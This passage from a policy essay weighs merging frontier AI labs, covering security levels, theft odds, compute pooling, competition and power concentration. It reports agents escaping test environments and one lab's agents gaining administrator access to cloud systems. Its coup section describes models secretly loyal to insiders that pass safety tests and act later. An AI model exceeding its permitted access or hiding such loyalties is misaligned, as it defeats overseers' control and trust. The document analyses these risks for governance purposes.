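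Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's that year, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. According to METR's list of publications, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about such patterns across the industry.

These incidents suggest that having several labs currently provides less variety than it seems to. Two companies with separate safety teams had similar failures in the same year. Each lab had to discover the problem for itself, which is a point in favour of pooling. But requiring labs to report incidents to one another promptly would also help, without putting every model behind the same safeguards.

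### Los Alamos and Livermore

A merged project might keep its variety by having rival teams. The US nuclear weapons programme did this within a state monopoly. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, was originally the country's only weapons design laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second laboratory, with the support of his colleague Ernest Lawrence. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, resisted at first, partly because its scientific advisers thought a second laboratory would take people and resources from Los Alamos. It gave in after the Air Force showed interest in sponsoring one, and Livermore opened in California in September 1952.

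The second laboratory, Livermore, struggled at first. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened, and Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, produced much smaller explosions than planned. But Livermore went on to design the compact warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, scientists at the two laboratories have reviewed each other's work on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

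A state monopoly can keep rival teams within it for decades, and those teams can usefully criticize each other's work when nobody can run the experiment that would settle a question. An AI project could similarly have two teams train models by different methods, with each trying to make the other's models fail. The project would have to split its chips and researchers between the teams, losing some of the benefit of merging.

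Livermore is weaker evidence about safety. Teller wanted it in order to get better weapons sooner, and an AI project's second team might likewise compete on capability. The commission could also have closed Livermore after its early failures. The people in charge of a joint AI project could close an internal rival more easily than they could silence a separate company, and they might want to if the rival found embarrassing faults or could discover that insiders had secretly trained a model to obey them.

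### RAND's five security levels

Even a perfectly safe model needs protection from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, each describing the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

| Security level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
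| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

Even the fifth level does not guarantee security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 at detailed requirements for that level, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation by attackers who may have expertise years ahead of anything public. Ordinary practice can be far looser. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

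AI agents complicate the scale because they work inside the developer's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of its own cloud infrastructure. An agent with such access is an insider threat even if no foreign spy is involved, so an alignment failure can cause a security failure.

### The odds of a theft

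Having fewer developers gives thieves fewer places to attack. Suppose each of four labs has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen over some period. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real risks.

| Arrangement | Risk for each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
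| Four labs | 10% | 34% |
| Four labs and a complementary project | 10% | 41% |
| One merged project | 10% | 10% |
| One merged project facing stronger attackers | 30% | 30% |
| Four labs with better security | 2.6% | 10% |

By this measure, a merged project is more secure than the four separate labs if its own risk of theft is below 34 per cent. It could be three times as likely to suffer a theft as each of the labs and still be an improvement. It should also be better protected, because it would have more money than any single lab and probably closer help from the government.

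Merging the labs would reduce the number of security systems that can fail, but Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why this advantage might disappear. A single project would be a more tempting target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might also be larger than all the labs it replaced combined, and the risk from employees and buildings grows with a project's size.

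The calculation also treats every theft as equally bad. A thief who robs one of four labs may get only the third-best model, but one who robs the merged project gets the best model in the world and perhaps erases the project's whole lead. If that theft did twice as much damage, the merged project would need to keep its risk of theft below 17 per cent to be safer.

The labs' risks may not be independent, either. The labs might depend on the same chips or software, so that one flaw would expose them all. If every theft hit all four labs, the chance of at least one theft would be only 10 per cent and merging would not reduce it, though the thief would get all four models.

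A rival could also catch up without stealing weights, by learning how to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this kind of knowledge and warns that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to give away some methods. If a merged project shared every lab's methods with all its staff, each spy could give away more. Los Alamos had military guards and censored mail, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design.

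The risk added by a complementary project depends on what it does. The rise from 34 to 41 per cent assumes that the project is a fifth developer with weights worth stealing. A European lab that published its weights would have no secret weights to steal, and a data centre that rented out chips would add to the risk only if a frontier lab kept a model there. A testing institute with copies of every lab's best model could add more risk than a fifth lab, because one successful attack might expose them all.

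Outside testers do have security failures. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers got a key to an account it used for publicly available models. It believes they didn't reach its most sensitive data, although they could in principle have accessed some sensitive model outputs. The damage seems to have been small, but a similar breach at a testing institute with full access to unreleased models could do much more.

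### Whether governments could protect several labs

The case for merging is weaker if the government can make the separate labs much more secure. In the illustrative example, four labs would together match a merged project's 10 per cent risk if each reduced its own risk to 2.6 per cent. That would be demanding, because each lab would have to cut its risk by about three-quarters. But the merged project would also have to stay at 10 per cent while facing stronger attackers.

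Improving security at the weakest lab might greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose three labs each have a 5 per cent risk of theft and the fourth has a 30 per cent risk. The chance of at least one theft is then 40 per cent. If the government forced the fourth lab to meet the others' standard, the chance would fall to 19 per cent without any merger.

Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several projects, though they note that they aren't security experts. The government could provide the protection itself, or set strict standards and make the companies pay to meet them. They think the companies would have a strong incentive to comply because so much money is at stake. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach RAND's fifth security level, which could supply the research that makes such standards affordable. Brundage's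 shared data centres are another way to protect several projects without merging them. Sharing would reduce the cost of guards and buildings, but a serious breach of one site could expose several labs at once.

The labs might still resist security rules that slowed their researchers down, and a government that is slow to regulate may also be slow to enforce those rules. A merged project would face the same problem, because somebody would have to make its staff accept the inconvenience.

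It also matters which thief a government is most worried about. Davidson and Hadshar think a merged project would probably be harder to steal from but a more attractive target. Better defences would keep out criminal gangs and weaker states, so dangerous models would be less likely to spread widely. China would have the skill to keep trying and a stronger reason to try. They therefore think a merger is more likely to limit the number of successful thieves than to stop China from stealing the models.

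## Would one project speed up or slow down AI progress?

A merged project would start with several labs' chips and all their trade secrets, so it would probably move faster than any of them at first. It might slow down later because it would have no competitors to keep up with, fewer independent ideas to draw on and more people to consult before each decision. Nobody has merged the leading labs, so most of these effects are hard to measure. The gain from pooling chips is the easiest to estimate.

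### What pooled chips are worth

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each pre-train their own general model, and the four models learn to do much the same things. A single project could use all four labs' chips to train one much larger model, or it could train one model of the usual size and use the remaining chips for experiments.

Suppose the four labs have equal amounts of compute, and the compute used to train the best models otherwise grows fivefold a year. Pooling their compute would make the largest possible training run four times as big. Ordinary growth would take ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years to do the same, so the merger would give a one-time gain of about 10 months of compute growth.

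Suppose the merged project progresses 20 per cent more slowly than the separate labs would have. It loses 0.2 years of progress every year, so the gain is gone after about 4.3 years. If the level of AI that matters most was two years away at the old pace, the merged project would reach it about seven months sooner than the separate labs would have, but if it was six years away, about five months later.

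The fivefold growth rate is still current. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, gives the same rate for leading language models since 2020. Epoch AI gives a plausible range of four to six times a year, though it has little data on the most secretive labs' models since early 2025. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain from pooling | Time until a 20 per cent slowdown cancels it |
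|---|---|---|
| Four equal labs, compute grows 5× a year | 10 months | 4.3 years |
| Growth of 4× a year | 12 months | 5 years |
| Growth of 6× a year | 9 months | 3.9 years |
| Growth slows to 2.5× a year | 18 months | 7.6 years |
| Pooling only triples the largest lab's compute | 8 months | 3.4 years |
| Four equal labs, but the merger itself costs six months | 4 months | 1.8 years |

Pooling the four labs' compute would probably give a joint project about three times as much as the largest lab has, rather than four. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute each lab could use at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind may have had slightly under 2 million, but this estimate is the least certain.

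The slower growth rate in the table is also realistic. Part of the recent growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do forever. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the labs' growth slowed to that rate, pooling would be equivalent to a year and a half of growth. A merger may therefore speed up progress more later in the decade than it would now.

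But progress also comes from better algorithms and data. If compute accounts for half of progress, 10 months of compute growth is worth only about five months of overall progress, and a 20 per cent slowdown would cancel that gain in about two years. If combining the labs' trade secrets let the project reach the same result with two-thirds of the computation, that would be worth another three months of compute growth. Outsiders don't know how much the labs' secrets differ, so it is hard to say whether this estimate is too high or too low.

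### Who wants more speed

Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission would welcome these extra months because they want the United States to reach AGI first. Patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover would welcome them too. Hausenloy and colleagues would not, because their plan is meant to stop capabilities from growing faster than researchers can make them safe.

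A project could also save the extra months for a later slowdown, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest. Pooling would suit that plan because its gain comes at the start.

Labs normally release several models while training compute grows fourfold, and researchers learn about each one before the next appears. If a joint project put all its pooled chips into one training run, it would skip those models, which could be a problem for safety. The project could avoid this by spending most of the extra compute on safety research and letting its training runs grow at the usual pace, but it would then give up most of the speed that some of its supporters wanted.

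Nor is a slow bureaucracy a good substitute for a deliberate pause, because slow approvals would hold up safety experiments along with everything else.

### How large a national project could become

Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the US government could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it consolidated the country's private AI compute and spent as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did. The run would use about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run known when they wrote, which would put the project about two years ahead of the trend.

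This figure is based on two estimates. The first assumes spending at the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, about 0.8 per cent, which would now be $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The second assumes that Nvidia's sales keep growing on trend, in which case the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

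Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could get that much power. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put the project ahead of other buyers.

Pooling alone accounts for about one of the two years. Berg and Ho say it would multiply the largest project's compute four or five times, which is close to the result of the simple calculation above. Much of the other year seems to come from putting a far larger share of the country's chips into a single run. That would be very disruptive, because most AI chips don't belong to a frontier lab's research programme. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like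 cloud services and Instagram's recommendations, and a national project would have to interrupt some of that work for more than three months.

Berg and Ho don't predict that such a project will happen, and they list several reasons why their estimate may be too high. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to act, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Large jumps in scale require trial runs, which take time however many chips a project has. They also leave out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices.

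The July 2025 estimate is now out of date in two ways. It assumed three years of spending before the end of 2027, and a project that started now would have little more than one. Private spending has also overtaken the Apollo figure. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about four times the $244 billion that Berg and Ho assumed. Government money would therefore add less than it would have in 2025, and a larger share of the government's contribution would come from putting existing chips under one management.

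### Where a slowdown of 20 per cent might come from

The 20 per cent in the example is only an assumption, but ordinary differences in management could produce it. Suppose labs vary in how well they turn chips into progress, with speeds spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.4 times the average. The best of four labs would then have an expected speed of 1.24. A merged project with average management would have a speed of 1, about 19 per cent slower than the best lab, even if merging added no bureaucracy.

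The project might do better than the average lab if it chose the best lab's managers to run it. But governments would have to identify those managers and agree to appoint them rather than share out the top jobs among the members. If the choice turned out badly, customers and researchers couldn't move to a better-run rival.

A single management would also choose all the research. It could pay for several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did, but if it rejected an idea, the researcher could not take it to another frontier lab or start one. Competing labs pay for very similar work, but Davidson and Hadshar think the extra innovation might be worth it. They also argue that rising costs will push the industry towards fewer projects but not necessarily towards one. If the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two projects could split the revenue and both still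 make money.

Commercial incentives fund the growth in training compute assumed in the example. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and growth like this lets a lab rent more chips. If a merged project sold less, or investors could no longer expect to profit from the best models, governments would have to replace that money. Otherwise, training compute might stop growing fivefold a year, and the project would lose far more than 20 per cent.

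### What economists have found about competition

The best-known evidence on competition and innovation comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*. They studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. They measured competition by profit margins, on the theory that companies with strong rivals can't charge much more than their costs.

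Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition and lower when competition was weaker or stronger. The peak was close to the typical industry, where margins averaged about 5 per cent. On the fitted curve, an industry with average margins of 10 per cent produces over a third less innovation than one at the peak, and an industry with no margins produces over 40 per cent less.

Innovation can itself change the level of competition, for instance if a successful inventor drives out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that had little to do with any industry's inventions, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the opening of the European single market, and the result hardly changed. They found the same shape when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically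 significant.

They explain the curve by how close the companies' technology is. When two companies have equally good technology, competition keeps both their profits low, and either can escape by inventing something better. A company far behind has less reason to try, because strong competition would leave it little profit even if it caught up. The leading AI labs are very close, so this theory suggests that competition makes them work harder and that a merger would slow them down.

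The theory doesn't settle whether one project would speed up or slow down AI progress. The study looked at companies such as British brewers and carmakers in the 1980s, and a merger would not have given them three or four times as much of a resource they were short of. The companies also all innovated for profit. A government project that wanted to beat China would have another motive, though it might lose that motive once it was well ahead.

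AT&T's Bell System is a closer match for a merged AI project. It controlled 98 per cent of American long-distance telephone facilities, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and the laser. So a monopoly can do outstanding research for decades, at least when it has a secure income and lets its scientists work on basic questions. But it may be worse at using the results. An official investigation in the 1930s found that Bell held 9,255 patents but actively used only 4,225 of the inventions.

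In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The case ended in 1956 with a decree that left the company intact but forced it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that other companies' later patents cited these 17 per cent more often in the first five years. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. In their 2020 version, which compares AT&T's patents with closely matched patents from elsewhere, the increase lasts.

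But innovation rose only outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a rival with free access to Bell's patents had nobody to sell to. A consolidated AI project that licensed its methods might similarly speed up progress in medicine or robotics without increasing competition at the frontier, because nobody else would be allowed to work there.

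A joint project would also find licensing harder than Bell did, because publishing its methods would help the rivals it was trying to stay ahead of. Some of the people who used Bell's patents were its own former staff. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, said that Bell's liberal licensing helped people such as William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, to leave and start the companies that became Silicon Valley. Under a ban on outside frontier training, a researcher who left the project could not start a company to train frontier models.

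### Google's merger of 2023

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would "significantly accelerate" progress. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Demis Hassabis, who led the combined group, told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

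A shortage of compute was one of the main reasons. Fortune (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that even Google didn't have enough for two frontier projects. This is strong evidence for pooling compute, because Google has more AI chips than any other company.

Merging took some work. Victor reported that summer, in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*, that the two groups had different cultures, computer code and views on remote work. Hundreds of people were then rushing to finish Gemini, the group's first joint family of models. A year after the merger, Pichai said in Google's *Building for our AI future* that it had helped speed up Gemini, though he was not a neutral judge because he had ordered the merger himself.

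Three years later the group was in trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in August that it had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and that well-known researchers had left. Google moved Hassabis to chairman and put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis said DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, and blamed departures and poor allocation of compute. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon a few weeks later, and that judgment now looks too harsh.

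Nobody knows how the two groups would have done separately, so this isn't enough to conclude that mergers speed labs up for a year and slow them down after three. Google might have fallen behind sooner without the merger, which has little to do with the public dispute with staff over defence contracts. Google also had to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic throughout, so the case isn't evidence of how a project without competitors would do. Merging two groups with the same owner should be much easier than merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose staff have no common employer to settle their arguments.

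The most useful lesson is probably that merging research groups doesn't end competition for chips. DeepMind no longer had to share them with a rival research group, but it still had to share them with the rest of Google. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* reports tension with the cloud division, which rents the same chips to customers. In a joint project, several governments would have similar arguments over whether to use the chips for training, for safety research or for members that wanted to run the project's models.

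### The human genome race

A joint project working alongside the private labs could change their pace while leaving them separate. The best example is the race to sequence the human genome, in which a public project and a private company did the same work at the same time.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his partners launched a company, later called Celera, that planned to finish in three years at much lower cost. *The Bermuda Triangle* recounts that the company had new sequencing machines, which could run around the clock, and a different method. Celera would read random fragments of the genome and have computers piece them together, instead of first mapping the genome and then reading it section by section.

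The public project responded by asking for more money and bringing its target date forward to 2003. It also decided to produce a rough draft first, to make most of the genome public as soon as possible, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. The two sides released their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original plan.

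*Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* gives Celera much of the credit, noting that the public effort had sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome in 11 years before the competition made it speed up. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of competition, because the public scientists spent part of those years mapping the genome, and better machines might have sped up their work even without a rival.

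The public project also helped Celera. The project's laboratories had to put new data online within 24 hours, and Celera combined that data with its own to assemble its draft, as *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* explains. If a public AI lab published its models and methods, OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise use them without having to publish anything in return. People who want the private labs to slow down might therefore see such a public lab as a mistake.

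Celera sold access to its data, reportedly charging drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year. Any company that wanted to make a product from a gene only Celera had sequenced also needed a licence, until the public project sequenced the same gene in 2002 or 2003. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) examined what happened to the 1,682 genes affected, about 6 per cent of the total.

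By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. Some of the difference arose because the public project had started with medically important genes. Williams allowed for this in several ways, including by following the same genes before and after Celera lost its rights, and still found that the rights had reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Scientists also knew less about the genes that became free in 2003 than about those that became free in 2002, and the 2003 genes had still not caught up years later.

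Williams doesn't conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera, because if the company made everyone sequence faster, the field may have gained more than it lost in research. She suggests that a government could have had both the faster sequencing and the research by paying Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain.

In the AI race, unlike the genome race, the private companies are already ahead. Celera put pressure on the public genome project because it looked likely to finish first. A public AI lab well behind OpenAI would not create the same pressure, so it would have to get close to the frontier before it could make other labs move faster.

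### Whether a public lab could afford to keep up

Coming close to matching the frontier labs would be expensive. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is more than the European laboratory's proposed budget for its first three years. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

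A fixed budget would be a bigger problem than a small one. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, so a public lab that spent $5 billion on training in its first year would need to spend about $61 billion in its third to keep up. If its budget stayed at $5 billion, better chips would give it about 49 per cent more compute each year, while the private labs' training compute grew fivefold. It would fall about nine months further behind every year. Investors have so far been willing to fund this growth, but few parliaments vote for budgets that more than triple annually.

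Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could use up most of the world's spare AI compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. If a public lab survived until then, keeping up would cost it much less extra money each year.

The United States could still afford to compete. An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year would be nearly five times what OpenAI is spending on compute. But the government would also need somewhere to put the chips, and a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. It could rent one sooner, but the price of an hour on an AI chip has already risen by about 30 per cent this year. Renting would raise prices for the private labs too, so a large public lab might slow them down slightly by outbidding them.

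Even with unlimited money, a public lab might not catch up with the leading private labs. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and still fell behind in coding. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up. But DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier with much less compute. A public lab could probably also publish models somewhat behind the best. Start-ups and universities would gain the most from these models, as small inventors did from Bell's patents, and the pace at the frontier would change very little.

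## Who would hold power, and who would get access?

If a consolidated project had the only frontier models, customers who disliked its terms could not get comparable models elsewhere. Some critics of a merger worry mainly about those customers. Others fear that whoever controlled the project could use it to take over a country.

### What competition does for customers

Competition gives labs a reason to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a single project would lack this incentive, so people outside it would probably get worse access. The project could keep its best model for itself, because no rival would be about to release a similar one. It could also sell only a weakened version, or refuse to serve a country that had quarrelled with its members.

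Prices might rise too, but that depends on whether the project is run for profit. Suppose running a model costs $2 for a given amount of work, and training a frontier model costs 33 cents per potential customer. The most that customers would pay for that work is spread evenly between nothing and $12.

| Seller | Price | Share of potential customers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| One project that maximises profit | $7 | 42% |
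| Four labs that just cover their costs | $4 | 67% |
| One non-profit project that spends as much on training as all four labs | $4 | 67% |
| One non-profit project that spends as much on training as one lab | $2.42 | 80% |

A non-profit project that trains one model, instead of the four the labs would train, could charge the lowest price. But under most proposals, the project would spend the savings on a bigger training run, which would raise the price back to $4 but should give customers a better model. MacAskill's project would have shareholders who expect a return, so its price might rise towards $7.

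Governments could cap the price, as they often do for electricity. It would be harder to regulate what the project released and when, because a regulator can't demand a model it doesn't know exists.

### The restricted models of 2026

Having several labs didn't give everyone access to the most capable models in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could find and fix flaws in important systems. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

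So two competitors made much the same decision, and a single project would probably have made it too. This weakens the argument that a merger would reduce access, at least for the most dangerous abilities.

It still matters who picks the users. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, says it is unclear how companies qualified for Project Glasswing. The group included Google, which could use Mythos to secure its browser, and the security company CrowdStrike, but not their smaller competitors. With several labs, a firm that Anthropic turned away could hope for access to another lab's model a few months later, whereas a single project's refusal would be final. But the law could require a public project to publish its criteria and hear appeals.

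Singh also notes that some critics saw the secrecy around Mythos as marketing. Years earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because it might be too dangerous, and the large-scale harms OpenAI warned about did not follow the model's release. When a lab says its model is too dangerous to release, outsiders can compare that claim with what other companies' models do, which would be impossible if one project had all the frontier models.

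Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that scientists increasingly need permission from a few individuals at a small number of companies to work at the frontier. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, because a lab can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. According to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, more than 50 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, backed a letter supporting such models. These companies have commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to people who run the models.

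Foreign governments also worry about relying on AI from abroad. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, calls renting AI from foreign providers a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). He too has a commercial interest, since Cohere sells AI systems that customers can run on their own premises. But if a joint project replaced the private labs, a country outside it would have only one foreign supplier of frontier models, and other governments would own that supplier.

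### Whether the labs are forming a cartel

The labs' plans to slow down together have already drawn complaints that they are dividing up the market. Gomez made this accusation on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. Amodei had expected something like it. He wrote that Anthropic is already accused of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself, because it supports regulation.

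In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. He objects to letting a few dominant companies write them and decide how fast the technology advances while receiving special treatment under competition law. He mainly compares this to bond ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings would count under its rules, and it never published criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later. Companies that issued bonds paid for their own ratings, and the rating firms later gave top marks to subprime mortgage securities.

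This comparison is most convincing as a criticism of the labs' plans for outside evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, so the company is again paying the firm that evaluates it. The article also argues that only rich, established firms could afford to comply with heavy regulation.

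The dispute reached court on 18 September, when four consumers alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the consumers treat this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, also warns that an agreement to slow development could count as competitors restricting output.

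OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the labs don't need an exemption to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could form a cartel like OPEC, because technology executives are too competitive and Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to take part. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

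Gomez and Amodei may disagree less than the word "cartel" suggests. Amodei thinks regulation covering every American frontier lab would work better than voluntary promises. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez wants the public and government to find the solutions in consultation with industry. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends accepting the companies' offer to help set standards, provided governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the standards.

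If only the leading labs slowed down, Cohere would find it easier to catch up. But if those labs wrote a safety test that was very expensive to pass, smaller companies might have to leave the market. Gomez's complaint is therefore more convincing against the standards body than against the slowdown, though the slowdown could still hurt customers by making them wait for better models.

A consolidated project would go much further than either plan, because it would end competition at the frontier. Governments might run it without a cartel's interest in high prices. But Gomez's question about who writes the rules would be harder to avoid, since smaller companies and other countries would have no rival lab to turn to.

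### How a merger would concentrate political power

Davidson and Hadshar worry more about political power than about prices. A merged project would have more resources than any current lab, and no Western rival with similar systems would be watching it. Rival labs have the technical skill to uncover one another's wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also gives each lab a reason to show that its models serve society rather than just the developer.

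Worse access would weaken everyone else. Davidson and Hadshar are thinking of future systems that could greatly increase what a person or organisation can do, so lacking them might be a much bigger handicap than lacking today's best chatbot.

The project would probably also be closer to the US government, because a president has limited time and can get more involved with one AI project than with five. The project could then draw on government resources that no AI company has, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

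### Secret loyalties and coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. Or a few people inside a project or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons development.

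The leaders of an AI project could also build models with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users but actually serve someone else. An insider might train such a model to pass every safety test and act on its loyalty only later, perhaps once the armed forces had put it in charge of military robots. The plotters wouldn't have to break into any systems, because the government itself would have installed the model. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

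Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for secret loyalties and sharing frontier systems with several groups of people. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if one project had all the frontier models. Checking for secret loyalties would also be harder, because most of the people who knew how to find them might work for the project.

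However, having more labs also means more people who could attempt a coup. Suppose the leaders of each project have a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power. If rivals with similar systems keep an attempt's chance of success down to 20 per cent, the total risk of a successful coup with four labs is about 4 per cent. A merged project has the same risk if its leaders would succeed 80 per cent of the time. In this example, keeping four labs is safer only if their rivalry cuts the chance of success by more than three-quarters.

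The 5 per cent figure is invented, and it may understate the risk from the merged project. The project's leaders would have more to gain from a coup than the head of one of four labs, and would probably work more closely with the people who command the army.

### Spreading control over one project

Brundage thinks people should treat where the most capable models are and who controls them as separate questions. He points out that electricity companies tend to become monopolies, so governments make them provide wide access. In the joint project he proposes, governments and the public would help decide how the models behave. The most important decisions would need approval from a wide range of parties, much as American states must ratify changes to the constitution.

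A member with a secret AI project might vote to delay the joint one to give its own time to catch up. Partly for this reason, Brundage suggests having randomly chosen people make some decisions. He also thinks everyone inside the project should know who can change a model's goals, and he wants strong protection for whistleblowers so that staff can quickly disprove any false claim their leaders make.

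His comparison with electricity companies has limits. If a power company breaks the rules, the government can fine it or replace its managers, and the company can't use its electricity to prevent this. The managers of an AI project, however, could use its models to look for legal loopholes, win over the public or hide what they were doing. Regulators might also depend on the project's own staff to explain what the models could do.

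MacAskill relies on several governments having votes, kill switches and parts of the encryption key. These safeguards would make it harder for the United States to misuse the project on its own. They would do less to protect countries outside the project if its members agreed to use it against them.

### If the first developer comes to rule

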